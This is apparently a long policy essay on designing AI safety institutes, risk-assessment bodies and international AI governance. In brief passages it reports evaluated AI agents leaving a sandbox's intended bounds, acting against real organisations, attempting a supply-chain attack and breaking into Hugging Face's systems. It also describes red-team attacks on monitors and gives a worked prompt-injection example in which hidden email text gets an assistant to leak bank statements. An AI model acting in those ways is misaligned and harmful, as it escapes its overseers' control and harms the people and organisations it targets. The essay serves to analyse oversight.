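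The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) put the usual cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year. The British budget therefore looks adequate for a research institute but too small for one that also has to license or inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that an institute can stretch its technical staff over too many tasks, for example by becoming a research funder. The British institute already funds some outside research through grants, although this may take less of its experts' time than doing the research themselves.

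### Access to models

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, made the best-known criticism of the British model in May 2024, after speaking to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation. It noted that three of the four leading developers had failed to give the UK AI Safety Institute the pre-release access it had requested. Those that granted access usually let evaluators prompt a model but not examine its training data, which made it hard to judge whether the model had abilities nobody had looked for.

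Its second criticism was that the institute tested models rather than products. Small changes to a product can alter how the underlying model behaves, so the version that reaches the public may differ from the one the institute tested. Safety also depends on who uses a system and what for. A drug regulator knows which patients will take a medicine and can weigh its benefits against its side effects, but a test of a general-purpose model reveals little about a particular app built on it.

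The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted evaluators to work with the regulators of particular sectors. It also wanted laws to compel access to models, training data and documentation, and to let the AI safety institute and those regulators block unsafe releases.

Access improved much more after that. In late 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A year later, the British institute examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The AI Security Institute says that by July 2026 it was running test attacks on the internal monitors that developers use to watch their own AI systems. This requires much more cooperation from developers than prompting a model does.

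The criticism about products has held up better. The institute has since studied 177,000 software tools for AI agents and run a pilot on AI in ordinary office work, but both looked at how people use AI in general. A hospital choosing an AI assistant learns little from a finding that the underlying model can't plan a cyberattack. The criticism is partly about missing institutions, since medical regulators and product certifiers are better placed than a national laboratory to test hospital software.

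The access is also still voluntary. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House made this request in September 2026, with the stated aim of securing American systems before sharing the new models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

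*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 12 October that Washington had dropped the request. The Cabinet Office announced the same day that the institute was evaluating the latest models, after work with developers and the US government.

The interruption lasted 17 days, longer than the middle tier of the institute's 2024 pilot was supposed to take. If a developer keeps to its launch date during such a gap, a test planned for before release has to be done afterward.

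The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It added that voluntary cooperation doesn't oblige developers to disclose incidents, or to act when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than they do. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* covers a proposal for a dedicated regulator that could compel access. The government's October clause for its cyber security bill would achieve part of this.

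Such powers are limited because most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access a condition of operating in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. A developer might still prefer to delay its British launch, particularly if its own government objected to the test.

Legal powers to demand access can't fully replace developers' goodwill, because evaluators learn more about a model when the engineers who built it help them. A sensible law would guarantee evaluators at least the model, its documentation and enough time, and leave deeper collaboration to voluntary agreement. If a regulator rather than the institute holds the power to demand access, the institute can maintain a good working relationship with developers.

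### Security

A testing institute holds things that criminals and foreign governments would want, including access to unreleased models and proven ways to bypass those models' safeguards. Its experiments can also be dangerous.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described placing an open-source AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

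In a more serious incident later that year, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute later investigated why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. On 1 October, the institute described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

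The institute deserves credit for disclosing the incident and publishing a follow-up about the causes, but the follow-up was another case of self-review. A new institute should arrange in advance for someone else to investigate its accidents. It also needs containment like that of a laboratory for dangerous pathogens. It should cut test systems off from the open internet where possible, give agents no working credentials, and have staff who can stop a test while it is running.

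### What to publish

The AI Safety Institute decided early on to keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could manipulate the tests, and to publish only some of its results. The AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* explains that the results often contain sensitive material. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one.

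The institute gives away Inspect, the program it uses to run evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Sharing the program while keeping its test questions secret lets others check much of the method without giving developers the answers.

Secrecy is a problem because outsiders can't tell a harmless omission from an embarrassing one. The American centre had stopped publishing its safety reports by November 2026, and the public couldn't know what they would have contained.

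An institute could reduce this problem by publishing a short record of every test, even when it withholds the results. The record would list the model version, the dates, the kind of access, and the risks that evaluators did and did not examine. Readers could then see whether the tested version was the one on sale, which would partly answer the Ada Lovelace Institute's worry. The institute should not need permission from ministers or the developer to publish the record.

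### The American arrangement

In the United States, CAISSI's voluntary pre-release testing focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The centre still works with its British counterpart. In July 2026, the two published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an AI model that trailed the leading closed American models.

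President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 does not mention the centre and gave the main role in assessing cyber capabilities to other agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to design a voluntary scheme for gaining access to the strongest ones.

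| Task | Who performs it under the order | Part played by CAISSI or its parent, NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the classified cyber benchmarks | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The three agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director |
| Setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, after consulting White House advisers, CISA and the Department of War | Not on the list of those to consult |
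| Designing the voluntary access scheme | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The three agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director |
| Choosing trusted partners for early access | Developers and the federal government together | None specified |
| Deciding whether to release | The developer | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the assessments may build on CAISSI's existing evaluations, which would bring the centre's expertise into the process. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, a draft from May did not include the Commerce Secretary among those to consult.

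The order puts measurement and threshold-setting in the same classified process. This seems to combine research and policy in a way that designers should be careful with, but the consequences are milder than that suggests. Crossing the threshold makes a model eligible for a voluntary scheme, and under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing. The NSA's director therefore decides which models deserve a closer look, but does not decide how much danger the public should accept.

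The arrangement would be much harder to defend if Congress later attached real obligations to the same threshold. Outsiders could not check a classified test, and the NSA, which both protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

The scheme gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. BGR Group reports that the May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Judging by the British pilot's timings, 14 days would be enough for automated tests and perhaps some manual work, while 30 would allow a fairly thorough examination if the testers started at once.

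### A shared international facility

Governments could jointly fund one large laboratory instead of building separate national institutes. This idea is usually called "CERN for AI", although the Simon Institute's catalogue showed that people use the name for very different institutions.

One proposal, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, is detailed enough to examine as a design. This European think tank wants a laboratory that would both develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and strengthen Europe's economy. It would have four kinds of programme:

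- foundational research, such as working out what happens inside a model or designing systems with mathematical guarantees
- scaling, which means building large models that use the resulting methods
- applications, such as cybersecurity or managing electricity grids
- hardware, including chips with tamper-resistant features for checking how people use them

At least a quarter of spending on staff and computing would go to foundational research, because the authors expect that money would otherwise shift towards work that produces quick results.

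Each programme would have a director with wide freedom to hire and award grants. This approach is borrowed from ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. A candidate director would spend three months refining and defending a plan. A successful programme would then run for five to seven years.

Management would also place each programme in a security tier. Universities and companies across the member countries would usually do the lower-tier work, which has the political advantage of spreading the funding among those countries. In-house teams at a secure site would almost always do the upper-tier work, such as research that could help attackers, with very little outside collaboration.

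A board of national political representatives would set strategy but keep out of daily management, much as the European Space Agency's council does. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling and deploying models. Companies could advise but would have no vote. The design also includes a plan for changing the governance, with extra checks once AI systems reached abilities specified in advance.

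The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area countries together with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later entrants could become partial members, who would pay less and see only lower-security work. The laboratory would publish its safer models openly, license riskier ones to approved firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use them without obtaining a copy.

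The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years. That is more than a hundred times the British institute's annual budget, mostly because the laboratory would build advanced models as well as study them.

A laboratory that builds models is also a poor substitute for a testing institute. If it earns licence fees from a model, it has a reason to find that model safe, and its expert boards would belong to the organisation whose work they were judging. If governments build such a laboratory, outsiders should test its models as they would any company's.

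A safety institute could use the cheaper parts of the design. Several countries could share a secure site, computers and a programme of foundational research without building a frontier model. The two security tiers would suit such a facility well, since most research on testing methods can be open but work on weapons cannot.

### Three jobs to leave to others

An institute with good scientists and early access to models will be asked to take on other tasks. It should decline requests to approve releases, sell certificates or decide how much risk is acceptable.

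The Ada Lovelace Institute is right that testing achieves little if nobody can act on the results, but this does not require the research institute to approve releases itself. A regulator can hold that power and use the research institute's findings. If a bad report from the research institute meant a ban, developers would have a reason to bring lawyers instead of engineers, and evaluators would start to word their reports for a court. Early signs that its reports are being treated as approvals include a company scheduling its launch around one and a minister answering questions about a dangerous product by saying that the research institute had cleared it.

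A company can create the same impression without the institute's help. Suppose a developer announces that a government institute tested its new model before release. The statement may be true, but many customers will take it to mean that the model passed. The institute may have had an earlier version for ten days and looked only at cyberattacks. It may also have found problems that it can't discuss.

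Before it accepts a model, the institute should agree with the developer on how the testing may be described in public. The agreement can require any public mention of the testing to give the model version and the risks examined, and to state that testing is not approval. It should also reserve the institute's right to correct misleading claims. That right will be awkward to use while access depends on developers' goodwill, because a company the institute corrects may soon have the most important model to test.

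Selling certificates harms a research institute more slowly. Fees become a significant part of its budget, staff spend their time repeating old tests for paying customers, and nobody wants to replace a test that hundreds of products have already passed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal for Britain would avoid much of this, because the institute would help write the requirements for evaluation firms, while the national accreditation service would judge which firms met them.

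Deciding how much risk is acceptable is the hardest job for the institute to refuse, because its evaluators need some idea of what would be alarming. In 2024 the AI Security Institute began identifying capability thresholds, meaning abilities that point to severe risk and should trigger some response. This technical work is useful as long as someone accountable to the public decides whether to adopt the thresholds. It is a warning sign when a technical report calls a risk "acceptable" without citing a public decision, or when a threshold moves soon after a popular model crosses it.

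MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first on their list of gaps. They want the government to set these definitions and answer to Parliament for them. Until it does, the institute's working thresholds are likely to serve as British policy by default.

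## Setting up the policy bodies

Setting limits on acceptable harm requires someone with authority to turn evidence into a decision. Older fields usually split this into two steps. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how bad a harm is. Risk management means deciding what to do about it, which can include accepting it.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

The US National Research Council set out this distinction in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. Congress requested the study during a dispute over chemicals that might cause cancer. Some industry groups suspected that agencies exaggerated risks to justify rules they already wanted, and proposed having a central panel of scientists estimate the risks instead.

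The Council's committee broke risk assessment into four steps. For a pesticide, for example, scientists first establish whether it can cause cancer (hazard identification). They then work out how the chance of cancer rises with the dose (dose-response assessment) and how much of the pesticide people take in (exposure assessment). Finally, they combine these into an estimate, such as one extra cancer for every million people exposed (risk characterisation). Officials manage the risk by weighing that estimate against the cost of a ban, the alternatives and what the public will tolerate.

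The Red Book, a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, rejected a proposal to have a central panel assess risks for the regulatory agencies, though people often cite it in favour of separate institutions. It recommended that agencies continue both to assess risks and to choose rules, but keep the two distinct by writing down each assessment, having outside scientists review it and making it public before choosing a rule.

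Moving the scientists elsewhere would not have taken politics out of their work, because an assessment contains assumptions that data can't settle. Toxicologists usually give animals high doses, so someone has to assume either that a tiny dose does a person no harm or that it does proportionately less harm. The committee wanted agencies to set such assumptions in advance, in published guidelines, so that officials could not pick whichever gave a convenient answer.

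The four steps fit AI reasonably well. Suppose testers want to know whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Red-teaming can establish that the model gives useful advice, and an uplift study gives a rough idea of how much difference the advice makes. Exposure covers how many people with bad intentions can reach the model, how well its safeguards hold and whether anyone can download it. Testers are least able to assess exposure, because developers and intelligence agencies hold much of the information. Without that information nobody can complete the fourth step, which is probably one reason many AI evaluations only describe an ability.

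Evaluators testing an AI model have to choose a limit on computing power, and that limit affects how capable the model looks. A policy body could consult evaluators and publish guidance on such choices before anyone knows which company's model the guidance will benefit.

### Glyphosate

The best-known case of confusion between the first step and the last involved the weedkiller glyphosate, on which the World Health Organization (WHO) seemed to most readers to have contradicted itself. In March 2015 its cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 a panel on pesticide residues, run jointly by the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

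The two bodies had answered different questions. IARC judges hazard, so its categories reflect how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. Red meat and night-shift work are in the same category as glyphosate. The residue panel judged the risk from the amounts people eat. A chemical could conceivably harm workers who spray it for years and still be harmless as a trace in bread.

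That doesn't fully explain the disagreement, some of which was about the science. Like IARC, the European Food Safety Authority judged hazard, but in November 2015 it found glyphosate unlikely to be carcinogenic. It had considered unpublished industry studies that IARC excludes on principle, and it weighed some of the shared evidence differently.

The classification had large effects that IARC had no power to order. California law requires the state to list substances that IARC has classified in certain ways, and businesses normally must warn customers about listed substances. The state listed glyphosate in 2017, but federal courts blocked the warning. Lawyers for American cancer patients also relied on the classification. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought glyphosate's original maker, announced a settlement of roughly $10 billion.

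Most evaluations of frontier models are closer to IARC's work than to the residue panel's. For example, a finding that a model can break into a corporate network identifies a hazard, but the risk depends on who can use the model and how well networks are defended. A law that automatically imposes a ban or a warning based on a test result would repeat California's approach. This can be reasonable if lawmakers considered exposure when they chose the trigger. They should at least know that choosing it is a decision about risk, which the testers will not have made.

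### Governments and the wording of science

Scientists and governments work together to make the IPCC's findings official. Scientists write the long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. Governments also approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, in sessions that can run for days and nights. The scientists attend these sessions and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters.

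The procedure makes the summary hard for governments to disown, because every government in the room has agreed to each sentence. It also gives each government a chance to remove what it dislikes. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter that delegates at the April 2014 session in Berlin cut almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject. He wrote that they did so because they would approve only text that made no government uncomfortable. The chapter stayed in the full report, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

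Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. Oweke argues that institutions that mismanage this tension lose authority and decline.

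Line-by-line approval would also be too slow for AI. The IPCC's full cycle takes five to seven years, and an evaluation of a frontier model can be out of date in months. Neither of the two main international assessments of AI has used line-by-line approval.

### International assessments of AI

The older of the two is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. Its mandate is to summarise evidence on general-purpose AI and leave recommendations to others. The latest edition appeared on 3 February 2026 with 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the British think tank BISI. More than 100 independent experts wrote the edition, and an advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries,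 the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits both to non-military AI. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They analyse existing research and must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. They may also issue shorter briefs.

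The resolution protects the panel's independence in several ways. Members have to disclose conflicts of interest before and after appointment. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. One co-chair comes from a developed country (Bengio) and one from a developing country (Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines). Funding is a weaker point, because the panel's secretariat has to rely on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which donors, including companies, must make publicly.

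The panel's members came from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). The United States demanded a recorded vote on their appointment, which should have been routine, and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The vote was 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

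At the same meeting, Britain asked the panel to agree on how it would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures. Every assessment body should do this at the start, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a mild sentence reflects weak evidence or a compromise between members.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, four months after its first meeting. It found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and it described the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic". Dozens of governance instruments are already in use, but their effectiveness is rarely measured. The report represents a "broad consensus", so members did not have to endorse every point.

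On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on an incident from that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), notes that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. It declined to predict a severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

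The panel's speed is an advantage. A body that needed 193 governments to agree on the wording would still have been negotiating what to say about an accident that involved an American company. The disadvantage is that no government has committed itself to the findings, and the United States had already rejected the panel.

The panel has also found it hard to stay neutral. Its preliminary report defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), the technology writer Eryk Salvaggio objects that this definition leaves out the people who design and train the systems, more so than the earlier definitions it derives from. The panel's report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, though Salvaggio's point about the wording seems fair. A definition is one of the assumptions that the Red Book's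 committee wanted people to choose openly, and lawmakers copy definitions from international bodies.

### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is supposed to be the political half of the UN arrangement. Governments, companies and campaigners meet for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and hear the panel's report. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after more than 1,500 written submissions. Its four themes were AI's opportunities and implications, divides between countries, safety, and human rights.

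The Dialogue can't adopt rules. Each year's two co-chairs write a summary, and the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. Those understandings will inform a later review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both bodies. During that review, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists the second Dialogue for May 2027 in New York.

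By December 2026, the UN had a working body for risk assessment but no international body for risk management. Building the assessment body first is defensible, because governments that disagree about rules may still accept a common set of facts. But the panel's influence depends on national regulators using its findings, and in most countries nobody is responsible for this.

### The Paris Declaration

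A smaller group went further with a declaration on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Macron of France hosted in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) give nearly identical versions of the text. The declaration is a political statement without legal force, and its signatories made three commitments.

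The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and test methods. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They expect NAAIMES, the existing network of national institutes, to help make results comparable.

Under the second, which concerns responsibility, signatories promised to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation.

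Under the third, governments, researchers and companies will share information about serious incidents and build early-warning systems. They will explore whether this needs a new cooperation mechanism.

The duties differ between the three groups. Governments recognised the need for laws on liability for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and committed to confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to being able to shut down a model under their control, even during training or internal use. They also agreed to work on clear internal governance with independent oversight. Researchers share in the common framework and the exchange of information but have no duties of their own.

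Several promises have large loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which could mean changing nothing. For models that anyone can download, developers only acknowledged the danger that users will remove the safeguards. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so it doesn't cover downloaded copies of a model.

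By 10 November, the Dutch list had nine governments and nine companies. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada's list lacks Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society organisations. The texts also differ by one word, "verification", which only the Dutch version includes among the areas that urgently need results.

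The missing signatories matter more than these discrepancies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. No Chinese developer is on either list. The leading American signatories could therefore make promises in Paris that their own government had not made.

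The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The missing limits are the more serious gap, because even an unenforceable agreement could have specified which outcomes its signatories considered unacceptable, and national regulators could have worked from that. The declaration leaves those limits to standards set by national authorities, and some signatories, including Britain, have no such standards for frontier models.

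The first commitment also puts evaluation and risk management in one framework, which governments, researchers and developers will write together. The Red Book's committee would have objected to combining the two. Developers know a great deal about testing models, so they should take part in discussions of method, but they should have no vote on how much danger the public will accept from their products.

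Scientists' roles overlap too. LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, signed the declaration, and Bengio chairs one international assessment and co-chairs the other. Few people have the standing to do these jobs, and the declaration is hardly partisan. But a government that dislikes a future finding could point out that its lead author had endorsed a policy text on the same subject. Assessment bodies could avoid the problem by asking their chairs not to sign policy declarations during their terms.

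### Certifying countries

The Paris signatories have no way to deal with a country that ignores its promises or never makes any. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a system around that problem. Some of the group worked at Microsoft, and others at universities and research centres. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. It would work as follows:

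1. Governments agree on minimum standards for how a country should oversee civilian AI.
2. Each country passes its own laws and sets up a regulator to supervise developers.
3. The IAIO examines the laws and the regulator, and certifies the country if they meet the standards.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They may also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.
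5. After a transition period, having these trade rules becomes a condition of certification.

Trager and colleagues use the word certification, but the IAIO's job would be closer to accreditation, because it would examine regulators rather than products.

The fifth step is clever because it would make sanctions harder to ignore. International sanctions ordinarily require collective action, and they usually fail because each country wants the others to bear the cost. Under the proposal, a certified country that kept buying cheap software from an uncertified neighbour would lose its own certificate, and with it access to every other certified market. Ignoring the sanctions would then require many countries to defect at once.

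The design is also meant to protect commercial secrets. National regulators would deal with developers, so a country with leading companies would not have to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. A country without the staff to supervise companies could ask the IAIO to do it. Trager and colleagues also wanted the IAIO or a separate organisation to share safe AI technology, so that poorer countries would gain something by joining.

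They suggested using a summit to set milestones, agreeing on the organisation's structure within six months, and starting with a small group if a large one could not agree. Three years later, no such organisation exists.

The banned goods would be hard to identify. When programmers almost everywhere use AI to write code, most software has some AI in its supply chain, and a customs officer can't tell which model produced it. The rule would probably have to be limited to a short list, such as access to the models themselves and products built directly on them.

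Economic power is a bigger obstacle, because trade pressure works when the countries applying it have the more valuable market. If the nine Paris governments barred American AI, their own businesses would suffer at once, and the United States might retaliate. The scheme therefore needs the United States or China, preferably both, among its founders, but the two currently favour different forums. The United States opposes a UN role, while *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), a study for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for a framework centred on the UN. China has also proposed a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

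### Comparisons with aviation and nuclear power

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO partly on ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, and contrasted it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Others prefer the IAEA as a model in the dispute over whether AI needs a joint research lab like CERN or an inspectorate.

| Body | What it examines | Who deals with companies | What happens after a failure |
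|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Each state's oversight of aviation safety | National aviation authorities | ICAO publishes the results; other states may restrict flights |
| IAEA | Nuclear material and activities, to detect diversion to weapons | IAEA inspectors visit sites; states remain responsible | The IAEA can refer the state to the UN Security Council |
| Proposed IAIO | Each state's oversight of civilian AI | National regulators, or the IAIO if a state asks | The state loses access to certified markets and possibly to chips |

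ICAO began compulsory audits of its member states in 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but powerful countries can use the same standards to restrict access to their markets. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet those standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the country's rating in September 2023. Mexico amended its aviation law during that period. Trager and colleagues hope conditional market access would work in roughly the same way.

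Aviation standards, however, drew on decades of accident investigations, and AI regulators can't yet say with similar confidence what good oversight consists of. A foreign airline has to land in a country to serve it, whereas people can use a foreign AI model over the internet or download it. The United States can discipline Mexico's aviation regulator because the US market is larger, but most leading AI developers are in the countries that would have to do the disciplining.

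A well-regarded regulator can also miss a dangerous product. Authorities around the world relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A certificate for the American or Chinese AI regulator would cover most frontier models, so a single mistaken certificate could do great damage.

IAEA inspectors give outsiders more direct evidence by visiting facilities, measuring nuclear material and comparing it with the state's accounts. They can do this because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, radioactive and hard to produce. An AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and an inspector who examined it closely might learn how to build another. Chips are more like uranium, which is why Trager and colleagues suggested exploring a registry of who owns specialised AI hardware. But counting chips would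 show how much computing a country could do and provide very little evidence about whether the resulting model is safe.

Two features of the nuclear system would be particularly unhelpful to copy for AI. Its inspections are designed to detect diversion to weapons, not to check that reactors are safe. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempts the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from the full inspections it requires of other members. An AI treaty with a similar exemption would leave out the United States and China, where inspectors would have the most to inspect.

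Country-level certification seems the better starting point for ordinary civilian AI, since it needs less access to secrets and can begin with willing governments. Direct inspection may be worthwhile for a few narrow promises, such as a limit on the size of training runs, where inspectors could measure something physical.

### What policy bodies should leave alone

A policy body may reject a scientific assessment, ask for more evidence or decide that other considerations outweigh it. It should not change the assessment's wording, or withhold it as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its experts' report on the Detroit reactor. The assessors should publish first, under their own names, and the policy body should then publish its decision and reasons. If governments want a negotiated summary, they can issue it as a separate document.

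Policy bodies should also avoid endorsing products. A regulator that licenses a product confirms that it has met certain requirements, and can withdraw the licence without much embarrassment, but a minister who has praised an AI assistant has a motive to doubt reports of its faults. Governments still have to buy software, but they can limit the implied endorsement by publishing their purchasing criteria and stating that approval for one office use is no guide to others. The UN panel's report includes a similar disclaimer that naming companies does not imply endorsing them.

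Policy bodies should decide how much risk is acceptable, though it is tempting to leave this to the testers because the question is unpleasant and the testers seem to know the answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually answered it publicly in 1986, when it adopted the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets that goal, but the commissioners had to choose the 0.1% figure and defend it, because no experiment could have produced it.

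Nobody can calculate the equivalent probability for a frontier model with any confidence, so an AI policy body will have to express its first standards in words. It can name the outcomes it wants to prevent, say how much protection it expects against each, and decide who bears the burden when tests are inconclusive. That last decision will come up most often. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late. Scientists can report how much they don't know, but it is the policy body's job to decide whether a company may release its model in the meantime, and if it doesn't, the developer will.

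## Turning research findings into requirements and tests

Once a policy body has decided how much risk to accept, someone has to turn that decision into a test that a laboratory can run. A research finding typically goes through six stages before a certifier can use it, and no single body should be responsible for all six.

### Following one finding

Suppose a researcher finds that an AI assistant with access to a user's email will sometimes obey instructions hidden in a message. The message looks like an invoice, but it contains an instruction in white text at the bottom to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The table shows the steps from this finding to a product test. The pass mark is invented.

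| Stage | Owner | What the owner receives | What the owner hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research result | Research institute, university or company laboratory | An assistant to study | A report that hidden instructions can make it leak files |
| Repeatable method | Research institute | The report | Test emails, scoring rules and software that other laboratories can run |
| Measurement standard | Standards committee | The method, with evidence that different laboratories get similar results | A published way to measure and report the leak rate, with no pass mark |
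| Threshold | Policy body | Leak rates for current products and estimates of the harm | A limit, such as fewer than 1 leak per 10,000 hostile emails |
| Legal requirement | Legislature or regulator | The limit and the standard | A duty on particular companies, with a start date and penalties |
| Test procedure | Certifier or testing laboratory | The requirement and the standard | A pass or fail for one version of one product |

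The researcher may start with only three successful attacks from a single afternoon. To turn them into a test method, the institute has to decide what counts as a leak, who writes the hostile emails, which settings the assistant runs on, and whether the assistant still fails if it asks the user for permission first. A second laboratory then has to run the method on the same product and get a similar result.

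The AI Security Institute takes two precautions that a standard could include. It calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts. It also adjusts prompts and tools to get a model's best performance on different tasks from the ones it scores, because reusing the same tasks would make the model look more capable than it is.

The measurement standard does not set a pass mark, because there is no broad agreement on how often an assistant may leak bank statements. For kettles, engineers set both the method for measuring the handle's temperature and the limit, and few people object, because nearly everyone agrees on what risk of burns is acceptable.

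Scientists can choose the test method, but the threshold is a policy decision, as it was for the nuclear regulators' 0.1% goal. Experiments can show that one assistant leaks once in 2,000 hostile emails and another once in 50,000, but not whether once in 10,000 is good enough. At one leak in 10,000, an assistant that receives a million hostile emails a day would leak a hundred times a day. A regulator might tolerate this in a tool that books restaurants but not in one that handles medical records.

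A test method can end up with a threshold that nobody deliberately chose. For example, a programmer might make the test software print "pass" above 95% because that seemed reasonable, and two years later companies may be advertising that they passed. The AI Security Institute aims to define in advance which evaluation results it would count as above a threshold, which would also make it harder to move a limit after a popular model crosses it.

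The law should refer to the standard instead of copying out the test, because committees can usually amend a standard faster than parliaments can amend a law.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

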